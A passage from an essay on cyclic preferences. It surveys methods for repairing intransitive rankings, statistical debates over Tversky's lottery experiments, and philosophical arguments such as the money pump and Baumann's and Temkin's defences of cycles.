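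The two ways of breaking the tie can conflict. The tenant's strongest preference may be for C over A, and she may still wish she did not have it, much as a smoker may crave a cigarette and reject the craving. She would keep the preference if she went by margins but reverse it if she went by her second-order preference, so the modeller needs a view about which should take priority.

### The cost of finding the nearest ranking

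Finding the nearest ranking becomes harder as the number of options grows. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav compares algorithms for doing this. An AI assistant could use such an algorithm to learn the preferences of someone inconsistent, such as a gambler whose cyclic preferences lead to predictable losses.

The first algorithm, EGEDmin, treats preferences as arrows between options and looks for the rankings it can reach by adding or removing the fewest arrows. Reversing a preference counts as two edits, one to remove the old arrow and one to add the new one. For the tenant's cycle, the algorithm returns all three nearest rankings.

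The simplest version of the method checks every possible ranking. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion rankings, and an earlier draft of the essay, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, called this method "absolutely infeasible". The later essay proves that another procedure gives the same results. It finds the smallest sets of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, then lists every ranking consistent with the remaining arrows. But niplav shows that finding even one nearest ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the number of options.

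This need not be a problem for someone choosing a flat. A program can build rankings one option at a time and store only the best order for each subset. Ten flats have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million, which a computer can handle easily.

Ties for the nearest ranking are harder to avoid. A tenant with separate cycles among her three best flats, her three middling ones and her three worst would have 27 nearest rankings. Across all possible patterns of arrows, niplav found that the average number of nearest rankings rises from 2.6 with three options to 9.4 with five, and to about 36 in a sample of patterns with seven. However, most of these patterns contain gaps or indifference, which also create ties. Among complete preferences without indifference, the average is 1.5 with either three or four options.

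The second algorithm, HodgeResolve, gives every preference a margin of 1 and ranks the options by the ranking part of those margins, discarding the circular part. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* explains that it runs in polynomial time and always returns a single answer, though that answer can contain ties. For the tenant's cycle, the ranking part is zero, so the algorithm makes her indifferent between all three flats. The underlying method also works with unequal margins. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, it ties B and C above A, whereas reversing the weakest preference puts B first, C second and A third.

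### Deleting comparisons instead

Another way to remove a cycle is to delete some of the preferences in it and leave those pairs unranked. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, uses this approach to infer the true preferences of someone who has a consistent ranking but sometimes chooses by mistake. Writing X ≿ Y when her choices place X at least as high as Y, the transitive core places X at least as high as Y exactly when, for every option Z,

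Z ≿ X implies Z ≿ Y, and Y ≿ Z implies X ≿ Z.

The transitive core ranks X at least as high as Y when X does at least as well as Y against every other option. This rule works well for the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of 200 grains of sugar or less. She cannot tell cup 0 from cup 1, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 201 and cannot tell cup 1 from cup 201. The transitive core therefore ranks cup 0 above cup 1. Similar comparisons recover her whole ranking from the least sweet cup to the sweetest, and Nishimura proves a general result of this kind for semiorders.

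For the tenant, the rule leaves nothing. Her preference for A over B conflicts with C, because she prefers B to C and C to A, and her other two preferences fail in the same way. Nishimura proves that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- It never infers a judgement that her choices do not contain.
- It keeps any preference that is not part of a cycle.
- The names of the options make no difference.
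- Reversing all her preferences reverses the result.
- If it infers a preference from her choices among many options, it also infers it from her choices among fewer.
- If it infers a preference from every set of three options that includes the pair, it also infers it from the full set.

The tenant's cycle is hard to repair under the axiom about names, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same cycle back. A rule that ignores names and returns one answer must therefore treat her three preferences alike. It can't keep them all, because the result would not be transitive, so it must either delete them all or make her indifferent between the flats. To choose one of the three nearest rankings, she needs further information that distinguishes the flats or her preferences between them, which a second-order preference can supply.

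Some cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose someone ranks four flats in the order A, B, C, D, except that she prefers D to A. The methods now give quite different results.

| Method | The tenant's three flats | The four flats |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Three tied rankings | A, B, C, D |
| HodgeResolve | Indifference between all three | A and B tie for first, C and D for last |
| Transitive core | No preferences | B over C and nothing else |

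With four flats, the preference for D over A seems to cause the cycles, because reversing it removes them all. The transitive core instead deletes five of the six preferences. With ten flats and the same kind of exception, reversing one preference leaves 44 of the 45 unchanged, while the transitive core keeps 28. Nishimura acknowledges the intuition that the exceptional preference is the main cause of the cycles.

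Deletion is more cautious because it never attributes to someone the opposite of a preference she has expressed. That matters if her preference for D over A was not a mistake. In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) are similarly cautious with risky prospects. They look for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory and fits her other choices in a certain way.

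### Ranking the rules that rank the options

A person can also form second-order preferences about the rules behind her preferences. Medina, Naeh and Segal (2013), in *Ranking Ranking Rules*, apply this idea to law. One of their examples builds on a 2009 case in the US Supreme Court about the promotion of firefighters, in which a city can use any of three tests:

- Test A is highly relevant to the job but produces racially imbalanced results.
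- Test B is moderately relevant and produces more balanced results.
- Test C is moderately relevant and produces imbalanced results, but employees have already taken it and are relying on the outcome.

Three legal rules each settle one pair.

| Rule | Preference |
|---|---|
| Relevance: do not switch to a less relevant test for the sake of racial balance | A over B |
| Balance: replace an imbalanced test with a more balanced one of similar relevance | B over C |
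| Reliance: do not discard results that employees rely on in favour of an equally imbalanced test | C over A |

No two rules contradict each other, but together they form a cycle. Medina and colleagues propose that courts rank the rules and apply them in order, ignoring any preference that conflicts with what the earlier rules imply. If reliance comes first and balance second, the court places C over A and B over C. Transitivity then implies B over A, so the relevance rule has no effect and the final ranking is B, C, A. Test C wins under the most important rule but comes second overall. Medina and colleagues trace the method to Rashi, a medieval commentator who used it to explain a Talmudic passage on the order of sacrifices.

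When three rules form a cycle, the first two always settle the ranking, so the result depends only on which rule comes last. The six orders of the rules therefore produce just three rankings, the same three that a single reversal can produce.

The method differs from choosing by shortlist, which eliminates options instead of preferences. Suppose the rules are ordered relevance, balance, reliance. The court would rank the options A, B, C. A shortlist would select C, because relevance would eliminate B, balance would then have nothing to compare, and reliance would eliminate A.

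Medina and colleagues would override a rule to avoid a cycle only when all the options have to be ranked together. If a court will only ever compare two of the tests, it doesn't have to override any rule. A tenant who will never have more than two flats to choose from might likewise see no need to remove the cycle from their preferences.

### Whether a second-order ranking can produce a cycle

In the firefighters' case, the rules create a cycle, which the ranking of the rules removes. Getting a cycle from a second-order ranking is harder. If the tenant ranks her three rankings (by rent, by size and by commute) and always acts on the top one, her choices are transitive. Ji's model does not help produce a cycle either, because the reference option is fixed for each menu and the tenant chooses whichever option has the highest sum of ordinary utility and ideal value.

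The order in which someone applies criteria can affect whether their choices are cyclic if some of the criteria don't rank every pair of options. The arbitrator who puts Pareto dominance before fairness makes cyclic choices, but if he put fairness first, he would rank the allocations in the order A, B, C. His priorities therefore contribute to the cycle, although he may have no view about which preferences he would like to have.

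A second-order ranking that changes with the menu could produce any cycle. The tenant might prefer to judge by rent when comparing A with B, by size when comparing B with C, and by commute when comparing C with A. But this takes three second-order judgements to reproduce three preferences, and it doesn't explain why her judgements change.

### Cycles among second-order preferences

A second-order ranking can select a repair only if it contains no cycle that prevents a choice. Nana Noumi and colleagues assume this by defining a hyperpreference as complete and transitive. Medina and colleagues accept that rankings of rules can form cycles but think they are less likely to than rankings of options. The cycles they study require reasons that apply to two of the options but not to the third, and they argue that such reasons are harder to find when ranking more general things.

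However, cycles can also arise when every reason applies to every pair, as when the tenant follows the majority of her criteria. She could use the same rule to decide which criterion she would like to live by. Suppose she cares equally about how living by each criterion would affect her savings, health and family.

| Consideration | Best criterion | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Rent | Size | Commute |
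| Health | Size | Commute | Rent |
| Family | Commute | Rent | Size |

By majority, she would rather choose by rent than by size, by size than by commute, and by commute than by rent. Each criterion corresponds to one of the three ways to repair her original cycle, so for every repair there is another that she prefers.

She might use a third-order preference to decide which of these second-order preferences to give up. But reversing any one of the three would again leave her equally close to her original preferences, and her third-order preferences could form a cycle too. The number of possible preferences also grows quickly with each order. Three flats have eight complete preference relations without ties, which form 28 pairs. A strict preference within each pair can be chosen in about 268 million ways, and a full third-order ranking would have to cover them all.

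In practice the regress may stop early, since someone whose preferences between flats are cyclic may be quite sure that size should matter most. Frankfurt thought a person could end a series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. A model can include such a decision, but some people may not make one. If the tenant's second-order preferences remain cyclic, the modeller needs a pair function, a majority rule or some other way to represent them, just as for her preferences between flats.

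## Whether people's cycles are more than noise

Researchers have argued since Tversky's experiment about whether real people have settled cycles like the one we gave our invented tenant. The experiment used five lotteries in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell. Much of the dispute is about how to test the same few data sets.

### Tversky's eight students

In Tversky's first session, 18 students each chose three times between neighbouring lotteries, such as a and b, and three times between the extremes, a and e. Eight usually chose the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance of winning between the extremes, as the threshold rule predicts. Tversky invited only these eight back. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from every pair, with other choices in between to make the repeats harder to remember. At the end of each session, each student played one of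 their chosen lotteries for money.

The first student's choices show the pattern that Tversky was looking for.

| Rows apart | How often the student took the larger prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 to 85% |
| 2 | 60 to 70% |
| 3 | 40 to 45% |
| 4 | 15% |

This student chose a over b 75 percent of the time and b over d 65 percent, but a over d only 45 percent, so the majority choices form a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky reported significant violations for five of the eight students.

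In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test. Tversky had measured how much worse a student's choices fit when the frequencies had to obey weak stochastic transitivity, and had judged the result against a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution does not apply because weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities. When a student's observed frequencies violate it, the closest permitted frequencies lie on the boundary of the permitted region, and the correct distribution is a mixture of several chi-square distributions. With this correction, only one student's violation was significant. Ranyard and colleagues used a more accurate method and found three significant violations.

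Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices instead. Six of the eight students violated the triangle inequality, but only the third student did so clearly, and the sixth student's violation was of borderline significance. The third student chose a over d 60 percent of the time and d over e every time. If a mixture always ranks d above e, it must rank a above e at least 60 percent of the time, but the student chose a over e only 25 percent of the time.

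Tversky had selected students who seemed prone to cycles, so Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated the prizes for inflation and added two more sets of lotteries, one with equal average payoffs and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 tests, two rejected the mixture model, both for the same student. At the 5 percent level, chance alone could produce two or three rejections.

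Failing to reject the mixture model does not show that it is true. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77 percent of violations, but this is an average over frequencies from everywhere outside the model, and the test would detect fewer violations close to the model's limits. They object to forcing people to choose, because an indifferent person's guesses can look like a cycle.

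### Bayesian tests and four replications

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models, averaged over all the choice frequencies each model allows. The table gives Ranyard and colleagues' figures for Tversky's students, which closely match Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's. A Bayes factor below 1 favours a model with no restrictions on the frequencies, and Ranyard and colleagues count anything below 0.3 as strong evidence against transitivity.

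| Student | Weak stochastic transitivity: p-value | Bayes factor | Mixture of rankings: p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 16.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 18.24 |

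The number of students counted as intransitive ranges from one to six, depending on the test and the definition of transitivity. The methods disagree about the first student. The p-value is high because at least one mixture of rankings fits the student's choices almost as well as possible, but the Bayes factor is low because most mixtures fit them badly.

Bayes factors for four replications of Tversky's experiment give strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20 percent of participants, and against the mixture model for about a quarter. Birnbaum (2021) reports in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, despite such results, concluded that almost all their participants were transitive.

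Ranyard and colleagues compared the transitive models with two that allow cycles, a noisy version of Tversky's threshold rule and a simple additive difference model. In the second, the strength of preference for the larger prize changes steadily as the lotteries get further apart. For the first student, the strength is 2.52 - 0.98d, where d is the number of rows between the lotteries. This is positive for one or two rows and negative for three or four. The model predicts that the student will choose the lottery with the larger prize 82 percent of the time when the lotteries are one row apart, 64 percent at two rows, 40 percent at three and 20 percent at four.

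The table shows the number of people in each experiment for whom a cyclic model had the strongest Bayesian support. Montgomery (1977) screened participants as Tversky did, but the last three experiments did not.

| Experiment | People tested | Best model violates weak stochastic transitivity | Best model also violates the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery | 5 | 4 | 4 |
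| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 16 | 11 |

Selection clearly matters, since 10 of the 13 screened participants were intransitive by the weaker standard, compared with 31 (40 percent) of the 77 others. But screening can't explain the whole result, because 40 percent is still a large share. By the stricter standard, 19 of the unscreened participants, or 25 percent, were intransitive.

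People's earlier choices also helped predict their cycles. Ranyard and colleagues based their predictions on the original pretests for two experiments, and on separate sets of choices by the same participants for two others. They predicted cycles for 29 people, and a cyclic model had strong support for 20 of them. It had strong support for only five of the 31 people for whom they predicted no cycle. Fresh random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to another, although a stable mixture of rankings could.

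The strongest evidence in these frequencies comes from people who violate both conditions on the same three lotteries. Such a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, and the three frequencies sum to more than 2. No mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2. Adding random errors to the mixture can't explain the pattern either, because errors pull each frequency towards one half and so can't have raised the sum. This assumes that each pair's error rate is below one half and does not depend on which option the person prefers at the time. These 90 people faced 900 sets of three lotteries in total, and their choices violated both conditions on 99 of them. Some of these violations probably arose by chance, since the frequencies can rest on as few as ten choices per pair.

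### Separating preference from error with response times

A person might err more often in one direction than the other, and then even her majority choices could misrepresent her preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, address this by also using how long people take to choose.

They start with a pair function like Shafer's, which gives each pair a strength of preference. Noise makes the strength vary from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses A over B whenever the strength on that occasion is positive. They make two main assumptions:

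- The noise averages zero for each pair. It can be larger for some pairs than others, and it can be lopsided.
- The stronger the preference on a given occasion, in either direction, the faster the choice.

The second assumption has wide support from experiments in which people decide more quickly when two options are further apart in value.

To test whether a person prefers A to B, researchers pick a deadline, such as one second, and count how often she chose A and how often she chose B within it. They repeat this for every possible deadline. If she chose A at least as often as B within every deadline, and more often within at least one, they infer that she prefers A. If she chose A more often within some deadlines and B more often within others, they infer nothing. A cycle counts as a real intransitivity only if every preference in it passes this test.

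The reasoning is that a choice of A within a given deadline means that the strength on that occasion, S, was above some level s, and a choice of B within the same deadline means that S was below -s. If A is never behind, strengths above s are at least as common as strengths below -s, whatever s is. The average strength is

∫ [P(S > s) - P(S < -s)] ds,

with s running from zero to infinity, so it can't be negative. And because the noise averages zero, the average strength is the underlying preference.

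Choice frequencies alone can be misleading. Suppose someone chooses A 60 percent of the time, and her strength of preference is usually close to 1 when it favours A and close to 2 when it favours B. Her average strength of preference for A is about 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 2 = -0.2, so she prefers B on average although she chooses A more often. Her response times show this, because she chooses B faster and B is more common than A among her quickest choices.

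The method can also distinguish a cycle from a mixture of rankings. Jim's adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. Suppose that each day her first, second and third choices have scores of 2, 1 and 0. She chooses the alumni centre over the library on two days out of three, each time by one point. On the third day she chooses the library by two points, so she should choose it faster. The method would then not infer a preference for the alumni centre, or a cycle. This depends on her choosing faster when the difference in scores is larger. If she took equally long over every choice, she would pass the test for a cycle even though she has a consistent ranking each day.

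Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, 48 for each of 20 pairs. In Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner, 20 for each of ten pairs. The table gives averages across participants.

| | Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro | Kalenscher and colleagues |
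|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Possible cycles for which the method identifies every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that are intransitive | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method traces to preference | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The last row is a minimum because the other violations, about 80 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in the other, could come from noise or from preferences that the method can't identify.

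Two participants in the Kalenscher experiment illustrate the test. Participant 26 chose the first lottery over the second 55 percent of the time, the second over the third 80 percent, and the third over the first 60 percent. The last preference fails the test, so the cycle may be noise. Participant 27 chose the fifth lottery over the fourth 65 percent of the time, the fourth over the third 90 percent, and the third over the fifth 60 percent. All three preferences pass, and their frequencies sum to 2.15, more than any mixture of rankings allows. Participant 27 chose the lottery with the better chance of winning when the two were adjacent and the one with the larger prize when they were further apart, which is the reverse of the cycle Tversky predicted.

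Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider their evidence conclusive, but there are two reasons for caution. First, people might make some choices faster for reasons unrelated to strength of preference. For example, a prize may be quicker to read than a chance of winning. Second, the proof treats the frequencies and response times as known exactly, but the experiments only estimate them from samples. Participant 26's preference for the first lottery over the second passed the test on the basis of 11 choices out of 20.

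Random choice can also produce cycles. If someone tosses a coin for every choice and takes equally long over both options, there is a 35 percent chance that, after 20 choices, one option is never behind at any deadline. If this happens for all three pairs in a set of three lotteries, the result is a cycle a quarter of the time. The participants were more consistent than that, since the method identified a preference for 57 percent of pairs in one experiment and 77 percent in the other. But some of the cycles it found may include pairs between which the person was nearly indifferent.

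### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

Another way to measure error is to give people the same choice twice in a short session. Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so if the person's two answers differ, at least one must be an error. With an error rate of e, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 - e). If they differ 18 percent of the time, the error rate is 10 percent.

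Three options form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of true preference, two of which are cycles. The model estimates an error rate for each pair and how often the person holds each pattern. Cycles that repeat within a session are especially informative because errors rarely produce them. Someone with a single ranking who errs on 10 percent of her choices will produce the more likely of the two cycles about 8 percent of the time, but she will produce it twice in the same session less than 1 percent of the time.

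We can't tell from overall choice frequencies whether a person's cycles are more than noise. In one of Birnbaum's examples, a person's preferences form a cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and a ranking the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, so her choices satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although her preferences are intransitive two thirds of the time.

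Birnbaum reports that two earlier experiments, with 1,405 and 136 participants, found very few people with systematic cycles. One reason is that the model treats inconsistent answers within a session as errors and changes between sessions as changes of mind, so a cycle counts only if it recurs more often than errors and changes of mind would explain. The few people who did have cycles also changed their preferences between two equally likely prizes when the chance of winning changed. Tversky's models and the one Ranyard and colleagues used do not allow this, so they may not explain those people's cycles.

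Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna (2018) had designed to produce cycles. In one set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays $15, $15 or $3.
- Y always pays $10.
- Z pays $27, $5 or $5.

Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Birnbaum used the four sets that had produced the most cycles in the earlier experiment. Students faced every pair twice in each of 30 short sessions, and Birnbaum analysed the choices of the 22 students who answered consistently enough.

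For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was a ranking. But there was significant evidence that seven had a cycle at least some of the time, and cycles made up about 14 percent of all the estimated true preferences. One student had a cycle an estimated 95 percent of the time. Another began with mostly transitive answers and then gave the same cyclic answers to every set of lotteries in the last eight sessions. That student's overall frequencies satisfied the triangle inequality for all four sets, so the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used would have missed the cycle.

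The experiment also casts doubt on that test's assumption that each choice is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. For 15 of the 22 students, answers were significantly more alike when sessions were closer together. People seem to keep a preference for a while and then change it, which is inconsistent with both a fixed ranking and a fresh draw for every choice.

If someone misreads a question in the same way both times, the true-and-error model treats the mistake as a true preference. The model also fitted the answers of three of the 22 students significantly badly, including those of the student who switched to a cycle.

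The choice of lotteries also matters. One student almost always had a cycle in two of the four sets and a ranking in the other two. How the lotteries are presented and who is choosing may matter too. With the same four sets, 44 percent of the preferences in Butler and Pogrebna's data have cycles under the model, compared with 14 percent in Birnbaum's. The two studies had different participants, and Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries had independent results, while in Birnbaum's a single draw decided both lotteries in a pair.

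### What data would separate the explanations

An experiment could combine these methods by presenting every pair several times in each of many sessions and recording response times. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Within a session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking with errors | Cycles rarely repeat | The same ranking keeps returning |
| Changing rankings | Answers follow a ranking, apart from errors | The ranking changes, and the pooled choices may form a cycle |
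| A settled cycle | The same cycle repeats | The cycle returns, and the preferred option leads at every deadline |

To estimate how common cycles are, researchers would need unscreened participants and several kinds of lottery, including some not chosen to produce cycles. Letting participants say they are indifferent would help separate weak preferences from forced guesses. Researchers could then use one set of choices to predict who will have a cycle, and in which direction, and test those predictions on new lotteries.

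Some of this can be done with existing data. Birnbaum suggests reanalysing the experiments based on Tversky's lotteries by looking at patterns of answers instead of overall frequencies. The Kalenscher experiment would be a good place to start, because it recorded response times and its participants faced each pair 20 times in a single session. If participant 27's cycle is real, it should keep appearing as the same three pairs are repeated.

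## Whether cyclic preferences are a mistake

Suppose that a few people, perhaps including participant 27, do have settled cycles. A good model should correct these cycles if they are errors, for example by finding the nearest ranking. But if a cycle can be reasonable, the model should keep it, because correcting it would attribute to the person a preference that she doesn't have and has no reason to adopt.

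### The money pump

The best-known argument that cycles are a mistake is the money pump. Suppose the tenant has the lease on flat A, and a dealer can offer her B and C. She would pay up to $5 to swap any flat for one she prefers, and the dealer charges $1 per swap.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Flat she now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | $1 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | $2 |
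| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | $3 |

She has the flat she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the first example of this kind to a 1955 paper by Davidson and two colleagues, in which the victim is a professor choosing between job offers.

Gustafsson does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dealer. The argument relies on a principle about luck: if certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Someone who rejects this principle can accept that the pump works and still see nothing wrong with cyclic preferences in a person who never meets the dealer.

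### Preferring a flat and agreeing to a swap

In the simple pump, the tenant considers one swap at a time. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last. If she had B at the third offer, she would pay to return to A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $1 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse. The first offer then amounts to C for $1, so she accepts it and ends up with a flat she prefers to A, at a price she was willing to pay.

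The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *a confusion about preference orderings* that the simple pump depends on confusing preferences over states with preferences over trades. Preferring C to A means picking C if one can simply have either. A person with preferences in this sense need not accept every swap to something she prefers, or refuse every swap to something she likes less. If someone who has A prefers C to A and A to B, and can reach C only by going through B, she should move to B even though she prefers A to B.

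On this view, going round a cycle does no harm in itself. If "flat A" covered everything the tenant cared about, she would be no worse off when she returned to it. She is worse off only because she also cares about money, which she spends on the way and can't get back. The loss of money comes from her surroundings, and a person who plans ahead can take it into account.

However, nostalgebraist is unsure what the planner should do instead. A cycle doesn't put the possible results in order, so it is unclear what the planner should aim for. This may be a more serious objection to cycles than the simple pump, and it helps explain why foresight does not always protect the tenant.

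### Pumps that work against foresight

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump for people who plan ahead. The dealer makes three offers whatever the tenant does, repeating any that she turns down.

Suppose she has already swapped A for C and is now offered B. If she declines, the dealer will offer B again, and she will accept and end up with B, $2 poorer in total. If she accepts now, she will also accept the last offer and end up with A, $3 poorer. She would pay more than $1 to have A rather than B, so she accepts now. By similar reasoning, declining the first swap would also have left her with B, $2 poorer. Her first choice is therefore between the same two outcomes, and she accepts then too. She makes all three swaps knowing that she will end up back with A, $3 poorer.

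Gustafsson points out a weakness in this version. To reason backwards, the tenant has to assume that she would be rational from then on even after making a choice she considers irrational. But a person who had just chosen irrationally might do so again.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by putting the payment first. In its pump, accepting any offer ends the trading.

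| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays $1 | The dealer makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B for nothing | The dealer makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C for nothing | She keeps A for nothing |

At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A with $1 less, so she pays the dollar, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. At each stage she would reason that she should accept, and accepting ends the dealing, so she never has to trust herself after a mistake. If her cycle would survive adding the same sum to every option, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000 at the start.

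### Refusing to trade

The tenant could resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson asks how this resolution would work at the third offer, when she can have C in place of A. If she still prefers C, she has to choose against her preference. If the resolution has changed her preference, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what she should do according to the argument. If she has made herself unable to accept, she has used an option that the original problem did not include.

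She might also care about not being exploited, which amounts to redescribing her options. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake. If she knows that she won't keep A without paying, she should treat that opportunity as already lost.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a subtler defence, called self-regulation, in which a person avoids, where possible, any option that could lead to a result she would never pick from the full menu. The tenant would never pick "A with $1 less" if she could have A, so she turns down the first offer.

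Gustafsson answers with another pump. Suppose the tenant has a ticket that gives her each flat with probability 1/3. The dealer offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to swap her flat for the one she prefers to it, for $2. She knows that whichever flat she draws, she will accept the swap. So refusing to pay the $1 leaves her with an equal chance of each flat and $2 less, while paying it leaves her with the same chances and only $1 less. She would never pick either result from the full menu, since she could have the ticket for nothing, so self-regulation gives her no reason to refuse.

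This is perhaps the most telling of the pumps. She would see each swap as an improvement after the draw, but the three together leave her chances unchanged.

All these pumps assume that a rational person always chooses the result she prefers at that moment from those still open to her. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept, but she thinks the money pump shows that people should not always follow their preferences among the options in front of them. The pump alone doesn't establish whether the mistake is having cyclic preferences or always following them, so much depends on whether there are good reasons to have such preferences.

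### Fred's lunch

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, offers such a reason. Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. He likes the more expensive dishes better. A price difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann assigns numbers to the advantages in each comparison.

| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
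|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | -0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | -0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | -0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. This is Tversky's additive difference model, with a linear function for taste and a steep one for money.

Baumann argues that Fred has made no mistake. Fred has two criteria, and doubling a price difference more than doubles its importance to him. Both features are common, and together they can produce a cycle. By contrast, Baumann would call someone irrational if they cared only about taste and preferred a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, because nothing explains that cycle.

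One could object that Fred should score each lunch separately and then compare the totals. Baumann replies that no lunch has a score of its own, because we can only say how desirable something is by comparing it with something else. He also says that people can form a preference among three options only through their preferences between pairs.

This may explain Fred's cycle without justifying it. The $4 difference that Fred minds is the sum of two $2 differences that he ignored, and he might stop ignoring them once he saw them side by side. Baumann places the burden of proof on Fred's critics and says that Fred can't be at fault if he has no better preferences to adopt. But a critic would say that Fred could adopt better preferences by giving every dollar the same weight.

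Baumann also replies to the money pump argument. Many theorists accept that indifference can be intransitive, as it is for the coffee drinker who can't taste a few grains of sugar, and Baumann thinks a dealer could exploit her just as easily. If being exploitable doesn't make her irrational, it shouldn't make Fred irrational either. This won't persuade Gustafsson, who uses money pumps to defend transitivity for indifference too.

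### Whether value depends on the comparison

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends cycles in what is better, not only in what people prefer. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) explains that Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the internal aspects view, how good an option is depends only on the option itself. On the essentially comparative view, it can also depend on the alternative, because a consideration that matters in one comparison may not matter in another. Temkin thinks "better than" must be transitive on the first view but need not be on the second.

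One of his examples is a choice he faced when buying a house. He could have no fireplace, a fireplace for $800 or a better one for $1,100. The better fireplace seemed worth another $300, and the cheaper one seemed worth $800. But $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace, so having none was better than having the best one.

Muñoz argues that preferences can be cyclic even when an option's value stays the same in every comparison. Each flat can have fixed scores for rent, size and commute, and the cycle then comes from the tenant's rule of counting wins. Muñoz suggests that the fireplaces work in a similar way, since the choice depends on cost when the difference in cost is large but can depend on comfort when it is small.

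If Muñoz is right, a modeller can record a fixed set of scores for each option and attribute the cycle to the rule that compares them. The model can then predict how the tenant will compare a new flat. If Temkin is right, the modeller may have to find out again, for each comparison, which considerations matter.

However, Muñoz does not think counting wins is a sensible rule. If flat A were $1 cheaper than B and a minute closer to work, but half the size, the tenant's rule would still favour A. The tenant has some excuse for using it when she can't tell how much one criterion should count against another, but only a weak one in a case like this. Muñoz leaves open whether any plausible rule for combining values produces cycles.

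Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, makes a different criticism. If which option is better does depend on the menu, Temkin's cycles combine judgements from different menus, such as A over B when only those two are available. There could still be a transitive ranking when all three options are available. It would have to reverse at least one of the judgements, since no transitive ranking agrees with a whole cycle, but a reversal is less surprising if the menu matters anyway.

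Handfield also thinks that theorists who accept comparative value would do better to say that some options can't be ranked. Many philosophers already believe this, and it is easier to defend against a money pump. A person with gaps in her preferences can protect herself with an extra rule, such as keeping what she has whenever she doesn't prefer the alternative, while a person with a cycle has to choose against her preferences to do the same.

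### The self-torturer

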